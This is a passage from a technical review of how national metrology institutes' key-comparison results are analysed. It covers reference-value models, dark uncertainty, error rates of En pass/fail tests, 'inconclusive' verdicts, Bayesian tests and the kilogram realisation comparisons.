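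Their own proposal is a systematic-effects model. Each institute has a long-run value Xᵢ, which its measurements would average if it could repeat them indefinitely. The reported xᵢ and uᵢ describe what is known about Xᵢ. The true value is a weighted sum of these long-run values plus an unknown correction C:

μ = Σ aᵢXᵢ + C

The distribution on C comes from treating each reported result as an equally plausible true value. The corrected reference value is then the simple average of the results, whatever weights the analyst started with. Its variance is the variance of the original weighted sum plus the average squared distance of the results from their mean. For the results from A, B and C, starting from the weighted mean, the variance is 0.667 + 1.556 = 2.222, so the standard uncertainty is 1.49 instead of 0.82.

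| Model | Reference value | A's deviation | U | What the deviation estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 10.83 | −0.83 | 1.15 | Zero |
| Random effects | 10.93 | −0.93 | 1.38 | Zero, with more scatter allowed |
| Systematic effects | 11.67 | −1.67 | 2.75 | A's own persistent error |

Only the last row gives an estimate of how far A's standard is from the true value. Thang and Nguyen later repeated the analysis with a range of true values instead of a single one and also preferred the systematic model. They thought the other two models unreasonable because both assume that all laboratories are equivalent. Their criticism is too harsh on the no-effects model, which is a reasonable hypothesis to test even if nobody believes it.

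The systematic model also has a weak point. The results alone cannot locate the true value, so Kacker and colleagues assume that it lies within or near the range of the results. If all three institutes were 7 units too low, A's interval of −1.67 ± 2.75 would miss its real error by a wide margin.

### The reference value as a constraint

A comparison has n results but n + 1 unknowns (the true value and n laboratory effects), so it is one equation short of a unique solution. D. R. White's 2004 paper, *On the analysis of measurement comparisons*, treated the reference value as the missing constraint, which picks one solution out of infinitely many.

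If the effects must add up to zero, the effects for A, B and C are −1.67, +1.33 and +0.33, which are the deviations from the simple average. If they must add up to zero after weighting by 1/uᵢ², they are −0.83, +2.17 and +1.17, which are the deviations from the weighted mean. On this reading, the choice between the two sets is a convention, and neither is closer to the truth.

Chunovkina and Cox (2003), in *A Model-Based Approach to Key Comparison Data Evaluation*, use the first constraint, so a deviation estimates an institute's effect minus the average effect of all the participants. The deviation's uncertainty includes only the random scatter within each institute, which makes the intervals very short. If A, B and C each had a random scatter of 0.2, A's deviation would be −1.67 with U = 0.33. The interval excludes zero, which means only that A's results reliably fall about 1.67 below the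 group average, not that A has failed anything.

Chunovkina and Cox check the full stated uncertainties separately, by comparing pairs of results. They recommend the approach for preliminary comparisons, where participants may not yet have agreed on an uncertainty budget and the main aim is to find systematic differences.

### Bayesian models

Kacker and colleagues' objection about random sampling has less force if the distribution of laboratory effects describes what the analyst knows about them, as in Bayesian statistics. Toman argues that this Bayesian reading also fits the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the international rules on uncertainty, better than the usual methods do. In *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Degrees of Equivalence* (2007), Toman treats each institute's result as the mean and standard deviation of a distribution of belief.

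How much the choice of model matters is clear from Toman (2005), in *Bayesian Approach to Assessing Uncertainty and Calculating a Reference Value*. Twelve institutes had measured the charge sensitivity of the same accelerometer, a vibration sensor. Toman analysed the results at 40 Hz in four ways:

| Model | Reference value, pC/(m/s²) | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One true value, no effects | 0.12892 | 0.000128 |
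| Laboratory effects | 0.12894 | 0.000167 |
| Stated uncertainties may be off by up to about a factor of two | 0.12894 | 0.000253 |
| Average of the institutes' distributions | 0.12893 | 0.000791 |

The reference values hardly differ, but the largest uncertainty is six times the smallest. The official report compared several estimators and justified the no-effects model on the grounds that their values were similar, but it did not give the uncertainties of the alternatives. Toman thought the laboratory-effects model was a good choice and treated the last row as an upper limit, because it suits comparisons in which each institute measures something different.

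Toman also admits that the laboratory-effects model is somewhat conservative. An institute's stated uncertainty already allows for systematic errors in its own technique, and the model estimates some of the same errors again from the scatter between institutes. An analyst can't separate the two without a full list of each institute's uncertainty components.

Elster has worked on models that estimate each institute's error directly. *Analysis of key comparison data and laboratory biases* (Chunovkina, Elster and colleagues, 2008) describes a method in which each institute supplies a probability distribution for its own bias. If the results and distributions pass a consistency test, the analyst combines them to get a revised distribution for each institute's bias.

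Toman and Elster (2010), in *Analysis of key comparisons*, instead assume that a certain number of institutes are unbiased, without specifying which. They analyse the data once for every possible choice of unbiased institutes and combine the results by Bayesian model averaging. If two of the institutes A, B and C are assumed unbiased, there are three cases. In one of them, B and C are unbiased and A is about 2.5 too low. The analyst still has to choose the number of unbiased institutes.

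### Dark uncertainty

Most recent work uses some version of the random-effects model, because scatter between institutes is often larger than their stated uncertainties can explain. Using routine analyses and international key comparisons, Thompson and Ellison (2011) found in *Dark uncertainty* that the stated uncertainties for a range of chemical methods were generally much smaller than the scatter between laboratories. A technical brief from the Analytical Methods Committee, also called *Dark uncertainty* (2012), gives two likely reasons. Analysts easily overlook contributions to their uncertainty and may unconsciously favour some of the information they use to assess it.

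Physicists have the same trouble with the Newtonian constant of gravitation. The results of hundreds of experiments still disagree by far more than their stated uncertainties allow. According to Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues (2020), in the *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual*, physicists looking for the cause have even moved a torsion balance from Sèvres to Gaithersburg, Maryland.

Nobody can measure dark uncertainty in a single laboratory, so the analyst has to estimate it from the comparison. The most widely used method comes from medicine, where DerSimonian and Laird introduced it in 1986 to combine clinical trials. It starts from the same chi-squared sum as the group test. With wᵢ = 1/uᵢ²,

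τ² = [χ² − (n − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ]

The numerator is the amount by which the sum exceeds its expected value, and the denominator converts this excess into a variance. If the sum is below its expected value, τ is set to zero.

Koepke and colleagues use a comparison in which six institutes measured the pollutant PCB 28 in sediment. The results had a standard deviation of 1.48 ng/g, while the median stated uncertainty was 0.545 ng/g. The chi-squared sum is 68.2, above the limit of 11.07, and the formula gives τ = 1.71 ng/g.

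Adding τ² to each variance makes the weights more equal. NIST's falls from 40% to 18%, and that of IRMM, the European Commission's institute in Belgium, rises from 3% to 14%. This moves the reference value from 33.30 to 33.60 ng/g. Adding τ² also makes the intervals around the deviations much wider. The table below is calculated from the published results with k = 2.

| Institute | Result (ng/g) | Stated standard uncertainty | Deviation and U, stated uncertainties only | Deviation and U, with dark uncertainty |
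|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMM (EU) | 34.30 | 1.03 | +1.00 ± 2.03 | +0.70 ± 3.71 |
| KRISS (South Korea) | 32.90 | 0.69 | −0.40 ± 1.33 | −0.70 ± 3.38 |
| NARL (Australia) | 34.53 | 0.83 | +1.23 ± 1.62 | +0.93 ± 3.50 |
| NIST (United States) | 32.42 | 0.29 | −0.88 ± 0.45 | −1.18 ± 3.14 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | 31.90 | 0.40 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | −1.70 ± 3.18 |
| NRC (Canada) | 35.80 | 0.38 | +2.50 ± 0.67 | +2.20 ± 3.17 |

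With the stated uncertainties alone, the intervals for NIST, NMIJ and NRC exclude zero. With dark uncertainty, all six include it.

Koepke and colleagues justify the widening by arguing that an uncertainty should cover every source of error the analyst knows about. Possolo and colleagues add that it doesn't matter how the analyst learned of a source. An institute may find a missing component by examining its own equipment, or the group may find one when it compares the results. Intervals based on the stated uncertainties alone would be too short.

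Institutes that failed now pass, which fits the purpose that Possolo and colleagues give for degrees of equivalence. They say the primary goal is to identify participants with "unusual" results, meaning those "beyond the range allowed by the model". They take the idea from a 2011 paper by Jones and Spiegelhalter on spotting unusual health-care providers. If hospitals' results always vary more than chance predicts, a test that ignores the extra variation will flag many ordinary hospitals. In the same way, an institute is unusual only if it differs from the others by more than the institutes usually differ from one another. The deviation is now compared with the group's actual scatter, so it no longer tests only the institute's claim.

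### The NIST Consensus Builder and the Decision Tree

The NIST Consensus Builder puts this view into practice with three methods. Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian-Laird method most suitable for ten or more results. They recommend a Bayesian random-effects model especially for fewer than ten, because it takes better account of how poorly a small comparison determines τ. The third method, the linear pool, averages the institutes' probability distributions, as in the last row of the accelerometer table.

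For PCB 28, all three give a reference value of 33.6 ng/g, with standard uncertainties of 0.77, 0.79 and 1.55 ng/g. A pilot could be tempted to try all three and keep the most convenient answer, which Koepke and colleagues call "statistical malpractice".

The Decision Tree helps a pilot laboratory choose a method by testing the results for consistency, symmetry and a bell-shaped distribution. Consistent results lead to a weighted average, or to a weighted median if they are not bell-shaped. Inconsistent results lead to one of three random-effects models, in which the distribution of laboratory effects is bell-shaped, heavier-tailed (Laplace) or lopsided. Heavier tails limit the influence of extreme results on the reference value, so the pilot doesn't have to remove those results.

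In a comparison of microwave power sensors, for example, the official report excluded China's NIM and Canada's NRC as statistical outliers and obtained 0.9161, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0027. The Decision Tree led to a Laplace model that kept all eight results and gave 0.9156, with a larger standard uncertainty of 0.0052.

Like CCT, Possolo and colleagues accept excluding results only for documented technical reasons. They therefore reject choosing the largest consistent subset of results, a subset similar to Toman and Elster's largest group of equivalent institutes. They also recommend a 10% significance level for the consistency test instead of the usual 5%, because they think missing real dark uncertainty does more harm than a false alarm.

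A small comparison may provide very little information about τ. For tin in tomato paste, four institutes passed the consistency test and the estimate of τ was 0.6 mg/kg, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 8.8 mg/kg. The upper end was eight times the median stated uncertainty.

### Two comparisons recalculated

Possolo and colleagues recalculated several official comparisons, including one in which ten institutes measured lead in lead-free solder. The chemistry committee's working group had used only the five results from isotope-dilution methods. The median of those five was 197.2 mg/kg, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.9 mg/kg. Germany's BAM was 1.1 mg/kg above the median and NIST was 2.2 mg/kg above. Combining the stated expanded uncertainties in quadrature gives an expanded uncertainty of about 1.0 mg/kg for BAM's deviation and 1.1 mg/kg for NIST's, so both intervals would exclude zero.

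The recalculation used all ten results, including INMETRO's 179 mg/kg, and a Laplace model. The reference value changed little, to 197.4 mg/kg, but τ was 4.3 mg/kg, which alone contributes about 9 mg/kg to an expanded uncertainty. BAM and NIST are therefore now well inside their intervals. INMETRO, 18.4 mg/kg below the reference value, would still stand out. Possolo and colleagues conclude that the original degrees of equivalence had unduly penalised BAM and NIST.

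The other case is the radioactivity of zinc-65, where the official reference value came from 18 results. The radiation committee's own form of weighted mean gave 29 740 kBq, with a standard uncertainty of 43 kBq. The Decision Tree's random-effects model gave practically the same result, 29 742 kBq with a standard uncertainty of 40 kBq. The model estimated τ at 96 kBq, about 74% of the median stated uncertainty. The degrees of equivalence did change, and nearly all their expanded uncertainties were larger under the model.

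Possolo and colleagues say this mattered most for Argentina's CNEA and Britain's NPL, which were 290 and 250 kBq above the reference value. By a rough calculation, their expanded uncertainties without τ are about 260 and 220 kBq, smaller than those differences, so both fail. With τ, the uncertainties are about 310 and 280 kBq, and both pass.

The zinc-65 case is better evidence for the method than the solder case. Both zinc-65 calculations used the same 18 results and gave reference values that agree, so the change comes almost entirely from how the analysts treated the scatter. In the solder case, the analysts also brought back five results that the working group had excluded because of how they were measured.

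### Whether everyone should share the extra uncertainty

In these models, τ is the same for every institute. A large error by one institute increases τ for everyone, which widens the intervals of institutes that measured well and makes the bad result look less unusual.

INMETRO's result accounts for most of the extra uncertainty assigned to BAM and NIST in the solder comparison. DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives τ = 2.4 mg/kg for all ten results and 0.85 mg/kg without INMETRO, which had not used isotope dilution.

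In a small comparison, the error can disappear altogether. If n institutes state equal uncertainties and the pilot uses the DerSimonian–Laird value of τ with k = 2, no institute's En can exceed

√(n − 1) / 2

With five institutes, the largest possible En is exactly 1. Suppose four institutes report 0, the fifth reports 1,000, and each states a standard uncertainty of 1. The fifth institute's deviation is 800, with an expanded uncertainty of 800, so its En is 1 and it passes.

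Koepke and colleagues reply in general terms that institutes that join a comparison tacitly agree to abide by its findings, including any component of uncertainty that their own budgets missed. This is partly fair, since an institute can't accept a comparison only when it supports the institute's claim. But scatter between institutes shows only that at least one institute's uncertainty is too small, not that every institute's is too small by the same amount.

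A better reply is that a pilot can calculate τ without the institute in question. The NIST Consensus Builder offers these leave-one-out degrees of equivalence as an option. With this model, unlike with a plain weighted mean, leaving an institute out can change whether it passes. In the example above, the other four institutes agree perfectly, so τ calculated without the fifth is zero and the fifth fails by a wide margin.

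For PCB 28, leaving out NRC reduces τ from 1.71 to 0.73 ng/g. NRC's deviation becomes 2.90 ng/g, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.86 ng/g, and its En rises from 0.7 to 1.6. NRC is the only one of the six institutes that fails when left out. This doesn't prove that NRC's result was wrong, since the other five could share an error, but the conventional calculation would have given the pilot no reason to investigate it.

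In *Interlaboratory consensus building*, Mana (2021) drops the shared τ and assumes that each institute's stated uncertainty is either right or only a lower limit. Eleven institutes had measured the activity of iron-59, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of right and understated uncertainties. Mana calculates how well each combination explains the results. The best one does so about 6,000 times better than the assumption that every stated uncertainty is right, and 9 times better than the assumption that all are understated.

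The probability that an institute's stated uncertainty is right is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is right. For NIST this is 66%. Allowing for the other 34%, Mana expects a new NIST result to fall within a range 653 kBq wide, compared with 235 kBq if NIST's stated uncertainty were certain to be right. An institute with a doubtful result gets a low probability, although its result still has some influence on the other institutes' probabilities.

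However, even the most probable of the 2,048 combinations has a probability well below 1%. Mana uses it for the reference value only for simplicity and notes that averaging over all of them is also possible.

The shared τ can also affect which CMCs an institute may claim. If NRC's interval of 2.20 ± 3.17 ng/g counts as a pass, a rule like the photometry committee's would let it claim its stated expanded uncertainty, 0.76 ng/g. But the interval includes zero only because the pilot assumed that NRC's real uncertainty was much larger. With τ included, its expanded uncertainty would be about 3.5 ng/g. If a pilot adds dark uncertainty to an institute's degree of equivalence, the institute should also add it to the uncertainty it offers its customers, unless it can show that the extra scatter came from elsewhere. Possolo and colleagues don't go this far. They say that their recalculations neither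 cast doubt on existing CMCs nor support new ones.

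## How often a pass/fail reading misleads

If a pilot treats En as a pass/fail test, an institute whose claim is right can fail by chance and one whose claim is wrong can pass, with or without dark uncertainty. Steele and colleagues thought a single deviation was weak evidence in both cases.

### Sound institutes that fail

Suppose ten institutes all state correct uncertainties and have no persistent errors. Each still has about a 5% chance of an En outside the range from −1 to 1. If we treat the ten tests as independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. In the other 40% of comparisons, at least one sound institute fails. (With k = 2, the exact chance is 4.6% for each institute and 37% for the ten together.)

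Running the group test first helps only a little. In *Degree of equivalence for KCs*, workshop slides defending the flow group's warning level, Mickan, Wübbeler and Li (2025) simulated data sets with purely random errors. In almost 25% of cases, at least one En was above 1 even though the set passed the chi-squared test. That is about the rate expected from seven or eight sound institutes.

Mickan and colleagues also give a real example, a 2017 gas-flow comparison among nine institutes. The chi-squared sum was 9.8, well below the limit of 15.5, but Australia's NMIA had an En slightly above 1. They ask whether NMIA should revise its CMC or request another comparison. Even if all nine institutes were sound, at least one would have an En above 1 in about a third of comparisons, so this result gives little reason to do either.

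False alarms are rarer when institutes overstate their uncertainties. Mickan and colleagues say this tends to happen in flow measurement because institutes estimate uncertainties conservatively. An institute that states 1.5 times its real uncertainty fails only if its result is more than three real standard deviations from the reference value, which happens 0.3% of the time.

### Wrong claims that pass

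Suppose an institute has a persistent error, or bias, equal to its own expanded uncertainty, 2u. If the reference value is exact, its results scatter around the En limit, so it fails only half the time.

An unstable travelling object makes the biased institute even less likely to fail. Pilot institutes combine the object's uncertainty with each institute's own, since otherwise drift in the object would make sound institutes fail. If the object adds a standard uncertainty of u, the limit rises from 2u to 2.83u while the bias stays at 2u, and the biased institute fails 28% of the time. If the object adds 2u, the limit is 4.47u and the institute fails 14% of the time.

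The table gives the chance of failing for several biases, assuming an exact reference value.

| Institute's bias | Stable object | Object adds u | Object adds 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1u | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| 2u | 50% | 28% | 14% |
| 3u | 84% | 55% | 26% |
| 4u | 98% | 80% | 42% |

The first row doesn't change because the rule holds false alarms at 5% however unstable the object is. In the other rows, a noisier comparison makes a wrong claim more likely to pass. Statisticians call the chance of exposing a wrong claim the power of a test. A 2015 paper by Wübbeler, Bodnar, Mickan and Elster treats this problem as a question of the "explanatory power" of degrees of equivalence when the measured object varies at random.

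Real comparisons often fall in the right-hand half of the table. In the gas-flow comparison whose pilot calibrated the travelling meter seven times, the meter's uncertainty was up to 1.24 times that of a participant's own standard, according to CCM. All the results were consistent with the reference value, but the participant with the ratio of 1.24 would have failed only 23% of the time if it had a bias of 2u. Frahm and Wright found higher ratios in other fields: about 2 for some participants in a thermometry comparison, and about 9 for one participant at the lowest setting of a pressure comparison. At a ratio of 9, an institute with a bias of 2u fails about 5% of the time, hardly more often than an unbiased one.

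The reference value's uncertainty also makes a bias harder to detect. In the 20-litre comparison, suppose INMETRO had a bias equal to its expanded uncertainty, 0.34 mL, and the other institutes had none. Even with a perfectly stable vessel, INMETRO would fail only 36% of the time, because the other institutes' results don't determine the volume precisely enough to test such a small uncertainty. Portugal's IPQ, which states a much larger uncertainty, would fail 49% of the time if its bias equalled that uncertainty.

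One object can thus test some participants far more severely than others. Hornikova and Guthrie found that the largest stated uncertainty in a comparison is often up to four or five times the smallest, and in one case more than 300 times. If the object adds as much uncertainty as the most precise institute states, that institute has a 28% chance of failing when its bias is twice its own u. An institute that states four times as much uncertainty has a 48% chance of failing when its bias is twice its own u. The test is therefore weakest for the institutes that state the smallest uncertainties, although their results usually count most in the reference value.

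An understated uncertainty is even harder to detect than a bias. Mickan and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons with four laboratories and 10,000 with ten, first with correct uncertainties and then with one laboratory understating its uncertainty by 30%. The patterns were similar, with only somewhat more extreme results when one laboratory understated its uncertainty. An institute whose real errors are 1.3 times as large as it states fails about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

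These rates also affect how likely a failure is to be a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results come from institutes with a bias of 2u and the other 900 are sound. With a stable object, about 50 of the biased results and 41 of the sound ones fail, so nearly half the failures are false alarms. If the object adds an uncertainty of 2u, only 14 of the biased results fail, and three-quarters of the failures are false alarms. The figure of 100 biased results is arbitrary, but a lower one would make false alarms a larger share of the failures.

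### Moving the limit

Changing the limit on En reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Malengo and Bich point out that physicists who adjust the values of fundamental constants use a stricter consistency rule, which for a single deviation corresponds to an En of about 0.78. The flow group's warning level is looser, at 1.2. The table compares the three limits for a stable object and an exact reference value.

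| Limit on En | A sound institute fails | At least one of ten sound institutes fails | An institute with a bias of 2u fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 12% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.6% | 15% | 34% |

The flow group's choice makes sense if most claims are sound and an investigation is expensive. A regulator who worries more about understated uncertainties would prefer the first row, but would then have to investigate at least one institute in most comparisons.

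Whether an institute passes also depends on its comparison partner. Malengo and Bich say that an institute that gets its calibrations from a second institute would do better to validate its claim against a third institute that is as precise as the second, because the En limit is then wider. If the partner's uncertainty is 0.8 times the institute's own uncertainty U, the institute can deviate by up to 1.28U from the third institute and still pass, but by only 0.6U from the second.

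There is a good reason for the narrower limit, although they regard it as an inconsistency in the rule. Any error the institute inherits from its supplier cancels when the two are compared, so the comparison is a sharper test of the institute's own work. If that work adds a bias of 2u, the institute fails 91% of the time against its supplier and 33% against the third institute. However, a comparison with the supplier can't reveal an error that both share.

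### Discrepancies in published comparisons

*Key comparisons* (2015), a paper in the journal *Acta IMEKO*, analysed the complete sets of comparisons in BIPM's database and found that most contained some discrepant results. It attributes the discrepancies mainly to systematic effects that institutes didn't know about or estimated badly.

The count alone doesn't establish that cause. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 14 independent results have a better-than-even chance of including at least one discrepancy, and many comparisons have more than 14 because institutes measure several objects or settings. In the volume comparison, for example, seven institutes each measured three 100 mL vessels. One result from China's NIM disagreed with those of five other institutes, but its results for the other two vessels were consistent with everyone's. At a 5% rate, about one discrepancy in 21 results would be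 expected by chance.

Other comparisons have too many discrepancies for bad luck to explain. In the comparison of ring diameters that Malengo and Bich reanalysed, five of the 14 institutes had an En above 1, and one reached 5. If every institute's claimed uncertainty had been right, five or more would fail in fewer than one comparison in 2,000. To separate systematic errors from bad luck, a survey would have to compare the share of discrepant results with the 5% expected by chance, rather than count the comparisons that contain a discrepant result.

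### An inconclusive verdict

Some flow metrologists propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", so that a pass would no longer support a claim that the comparison couldn't have tested. *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons* (Wright, Toman and colleagues, 2016) proposes several criteria for deciding when a result is inconclusive. It also examines how En and the alternatives behave as the uncertainty of the transfer standard, the travelling object, grows relative to a laboratory's own.

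Frahm and Wright later applied two of these criteria to recent flow comparisons. Under Criterion B, the pilot combines the object's uncertainty with the scatter of the institute's repeated readings and divides the total by the uncertainty of the institute's reference standard. If the ratio is above 2, the result is inconclusive.

This would have changed several verdicts. In one regional comparison of liquid flow, two laboratories easily passed the En test and seemed to confirm claims of 0.03% or better. But the travelling turbine meter had drifted by up to 0.23% between 2009 and 2012, so both results became inconclusive. In the key comparison CCM.FF-K1.2015, every laboratory passed when tested with a turbine meter that was sensitive to swirl in the pipe. The ratios were as high as 12, and Frahm and Wright class all these results as inconclusive. A second, more stable meter provided usable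 results.

They include the scatter of readings because unsteady work otherwise helps an institute pass. They took one laboratory's real data, with an En of 1.03, and doubled the standard deviation of its readings. En fell to 0.79 while the ratio rose from 1.20 to 2.27, so Criterion B would have called the noisier result inconclusive. (They list 1.03 as a pass, although it is just over the limit.)

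A pass that counts as conclusive under Criterion B can still be weak evidence, because a ratio below 2 is not very demanding. At a ratio of exactly 2, an institute with a bias of 2u has a 14% chance of failing. The bias would have to be about 4.5u, more than twice the claimed expanded uncertainty, for that chance to reach one half.

Criterion D also considers how close the result was. It uses the share of the distribution around the reference value that is inside the institute's claimed 95% interval, and the result is inconclusive if that share is below 0.35. This is almost the same as Malengo and Bich's conformance probability, except that Criterion D's interval includes only the uncertainty of the institute's own standard. Frahm and Wright give four examples, all of which pass on En alone.

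| Comparison | En | Ratio (Criterion B) | Share (Criterion D) | Verdict under B | Verdict under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCM.FF-K1.2015, first case | 0.34 | 1.46 | 0.90 | Pass | Pass |
| COOMET.M.FF-S2, first case | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.22 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| CCM.FF-K1.2015, second case | 0.08 | 2.19 | 0.93 | Inconclusive | Pass |
| COOMET.M.FF-S2, second case | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |

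The second row best supports Criterion D. That institute's deviation was about a third larger than its claimed expanded uncertainty, and it passed only because the meter was unstable.

The third row is less convincing. Frahm and Wright prefer the verdict under Criterion D because the result was so close to the reference value. But the share of 0.93 leaves out how far the meter may have shifted while that institute was using it. When this shift is included, the probability that the institute's own error was within its claim falls to roughly 60%, so the cautious verdict under Criterion B seems fairer.

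Both criteria also need their steps reordered. Frahm and Wright first decide whether a result is conclusive and apply En only if it is. An institute 20 standard uncertainties from the reference value would then be "inconclusive" under B if its ratio were 2.5, although its En would be about 3.7. It would also be inconclusive under D, because none of the distribution would be inside its interval. If the pilot checks En first, clear failures are still reported as failures, and only results that pass can be called inconclusive.

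Even in that order, inconclusive results would be common. Suppose the object adds 2u and the reference value is exact. Under Criterion D, a sound institute passes 62% of the time, fails 5% of the time and gets an inconclusive result 33% of the time. For an institute with a bias of 2u, the figures are 45%, 14% and 41%. These figures are similar because relabelling a result adds no information about the institute, but it does mean that fewer institutes, sound or biased, can present an uninformative pass as proof.

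An institute does not necessarily lose its CMC after an inconclusive result. Frahm and Wright note that the CIPM's rules allow reviewers to accept other evidence, and they see the criteria as aids to the reviewers' judgement.

Malengo and Bich disagree with treating instability as a loss of power. They regard it as an uncertainty in the quantity being measured, which should affect every institute's estimate. It should therefore widen both the distribution around the reference value and the tolerance an institute has to meet. On this approach, the institute in the second row has a conformance probability of about 91% and would be accepted. But the tolerance it meets is nearly twice its claim for its own standard. A customer with a stable instrument relies on the smaller figure, which the comparison didn't confirm. Malengo and Bich themselves say that the case of an unstable object needs more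 investigation.

The committees have adopted only parts of this. The flow group proposed the limit of 2 and offers pilots a spreadsheet with the criteria. Under CCM's report template, pilots should note when the object was not good enough to support some institutes' CMCs, but the template has no "inconclusive" category. Frahm spoke on flow at BIPM's *CCM Webinar on Transfer Standards* (2025), and according to the announcement, discussing inconclusive results gives a more differentiated picture than En alone. The decisions CCM listed four months later concerned appointments, new comparisons and new working-group members.

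### Bayesian tests of a claim

A reviewer usually wants to know how probable it is that a claim is right, and En doesn't give that probability. Wübbeler, Bodnar and Elster (2016), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing for key comparisons*, developed a test that does. The consultative committee first expresses its trust in the institute's claim as a probability, which the comparison results then raise or lower. Wübbeler and colleagues tried the method on two key comparisons, one of gauge blocks and the one that included the 20-litre vessels.

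The test compares two hypotheses. The first is that the institute has no laboratory effect beyond its stated uncertainty. The second is that it has such an effect, with a value drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second, so a small factor is evidence against the first.

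For one institute and its deviation, the smallest possible Bayes factor has a simple formula. With z = 2|En| and z greater than 1, it is

B = z × exp(−(z² − 1) / 2)

This minimum assumes the distribution width least favourable to the institute. Multiplying the committee's initial odds that the claim is right by B gives the final odds. The table therefore shows the lowest final probability that the claim is right, for committees that start at 50% and 90%.

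| En | Smallest Bayes factor | Claim is right, starting from 50% | Claim is right, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 31% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 5% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 2% |

An En of exactly 1 is therefore much weaker evidence against a claim than "95%" suggests. On the scale that Mickan and colleagues use, a factor above 0.31 is barely worth mentioning, and the evidence becomes "substantial" only when En reaches about 1.1. This supports the flow group's warning level, and NMIA would have had no strong reason to change its CMC. INMETRO's micropipette result, with an En of about 1.5, would persuade a neutral committee that something was wrong. A committee that was 90% confident in the claim beforehand would still give it about one chance in three of being right.

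Reviewers already use their opinions of an institute when they judge its results. With the Bayesian test, they have to state these opinions as a number. This is the reply to a critic who objects that the test makes the verdict depend on the committee's opinion, and that institutes with a good reputation would find it easier to pass.

The assumed size of the laboratory effect is a more serious problem. For an En of 1, the width least favourable to the institute's claim is about 1.7 times the standard uncertainty of the deviation. If the committee instead assumes a width of ten times that uncertainty, the Bayes factor becomes 1.4, and a neutral committee should raise its confidence in the claim from 50% to 58%. Whether the same measurement counts for or against the institute therefore depends on the assumed width, which the comparison doesn't provide.

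In *A study of prior sensitivity in random effects models*, Demeyer and Wübbeler (2026) found a related problem with the prior for dark uncertainty. When they varied the assumptions about the scatter between laboratories, in simulations and in a real comparison of oxygen in nitrogen, Bayes factors changed strongly but decisions based on 95% intervals were fairly stable. The finding deserves particular weight because Wübbeler helped to develop the Bayesian test.

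Kacker, Forbes and colleagues (2008) suggested another Bayesian measure, which could serve as the degree of equivalence. It is the probability that new data generated from the fitted model would disagree at least as much as the actual results. It avoids a fixed cutoff, but when the measured object is unstable, a high value would be as uninformative as a low En.

No committee appears to have made the Bayesian test a rule. Mickan and colleagues sketch a procedure in which a pilot would exclude an institute from the reference value if the probability of its claim fell below a threshold. They don't give the threshold, and they say clear rules for applying the test still need to be developed.

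They also plan to use earlier comparisons as prior knowledge, which would address the low power. Their example is PTB's results in three European gas-flow comparisons with almost the same design, the first in 2007. If an institute has a bias of 2u and its other errors vary independently, averaging three comparisons raises its chance of failing from 50% to 93% when the object is stable, and from 28% to 67% when the object adds an uncertainty of u. But if a sound institute makes the same error every time, the average is no closer to zero than a single result, and the tighter limit would fail that institute 25% of the time. The pilot would need to know which parts of each uncertainty budget change from one comparison to the next.

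## A test case: comparing national realisations of the kilogram

CCM, the committee for mass, has run the same key comparison three times since 2019, with many of the same participants. Until 20 May 2019, a platinum-iridium cylinder at BIPM, called the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK), had a mass of exactly 1 kg by definition. The definition now rests on a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. Any institute with a suitable experiment can therefore realise the kilogram for itself.

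Institutes use two methods to realise the kilogram. A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force, which quantum electrical standards relate to the Planck constant. China's NIM uses a similar instrument, the joule balance. In the X-ray crystal density method, metrologists calculate the number of atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28, multiply it by the mass of one atom and add the mass of the surface layers.

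In the series, called CCM.M-K8, each participant uses its own experiment to find the mass of one or two 1 kg standards and sends them to BIPM. BIPM weighs them all against the same platinum-iridium standard, so an error in the value of that standard cancels when BIPM compares the institutes.

### Three rounds

Stock, Conceição and colleagues reported the first round in *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations CCM.M-K8.2019* (2020), the second in *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations CCM.M-K8.2021* (2023) and the third in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (2026). The masses below are in micrograms (µg), or billionths of a kilogram. Results and reference values are differences from the BIPM mass unit, which preserves the value of the IPK. The last row is calculated from the published results.

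| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Reference value (standard uncertainty) | −18.8 (7.5) | −15.2 (7.4) | −10.7 (6.4) |
| Lowest and highest result | −40, +54 | −46, +48 | −51, +10 |
| Chi-squared sum (limit) | 7.8 (12.6) | 8.9 (15.5) | 5.5 (16.9) |
| Deviation of Canada's NRC | +15.4 ± 18.1 | +19.0 ± 16.7 | +20.2 ± 19.8 |
| Deviation of Germany's PTB | −21.0 ± 20.9 | −31.1 ± 24.3 | −7.8 ± 24.1 |
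| Deviation of NIST | +0.3 ± 51.9 | −0.6 ± 51.1 | −4.3 ± 23.6 |
| NRC minus PTB | 36 ± 35 | 50 ± 36 | 28 ± 36 |

All three sets passed the consistency test. (The 2019 sum isn't comparable with the other two, because the pilot divided by the uncertainty of each deviation instead of the institute's own. The later formula gives about 5.2.)

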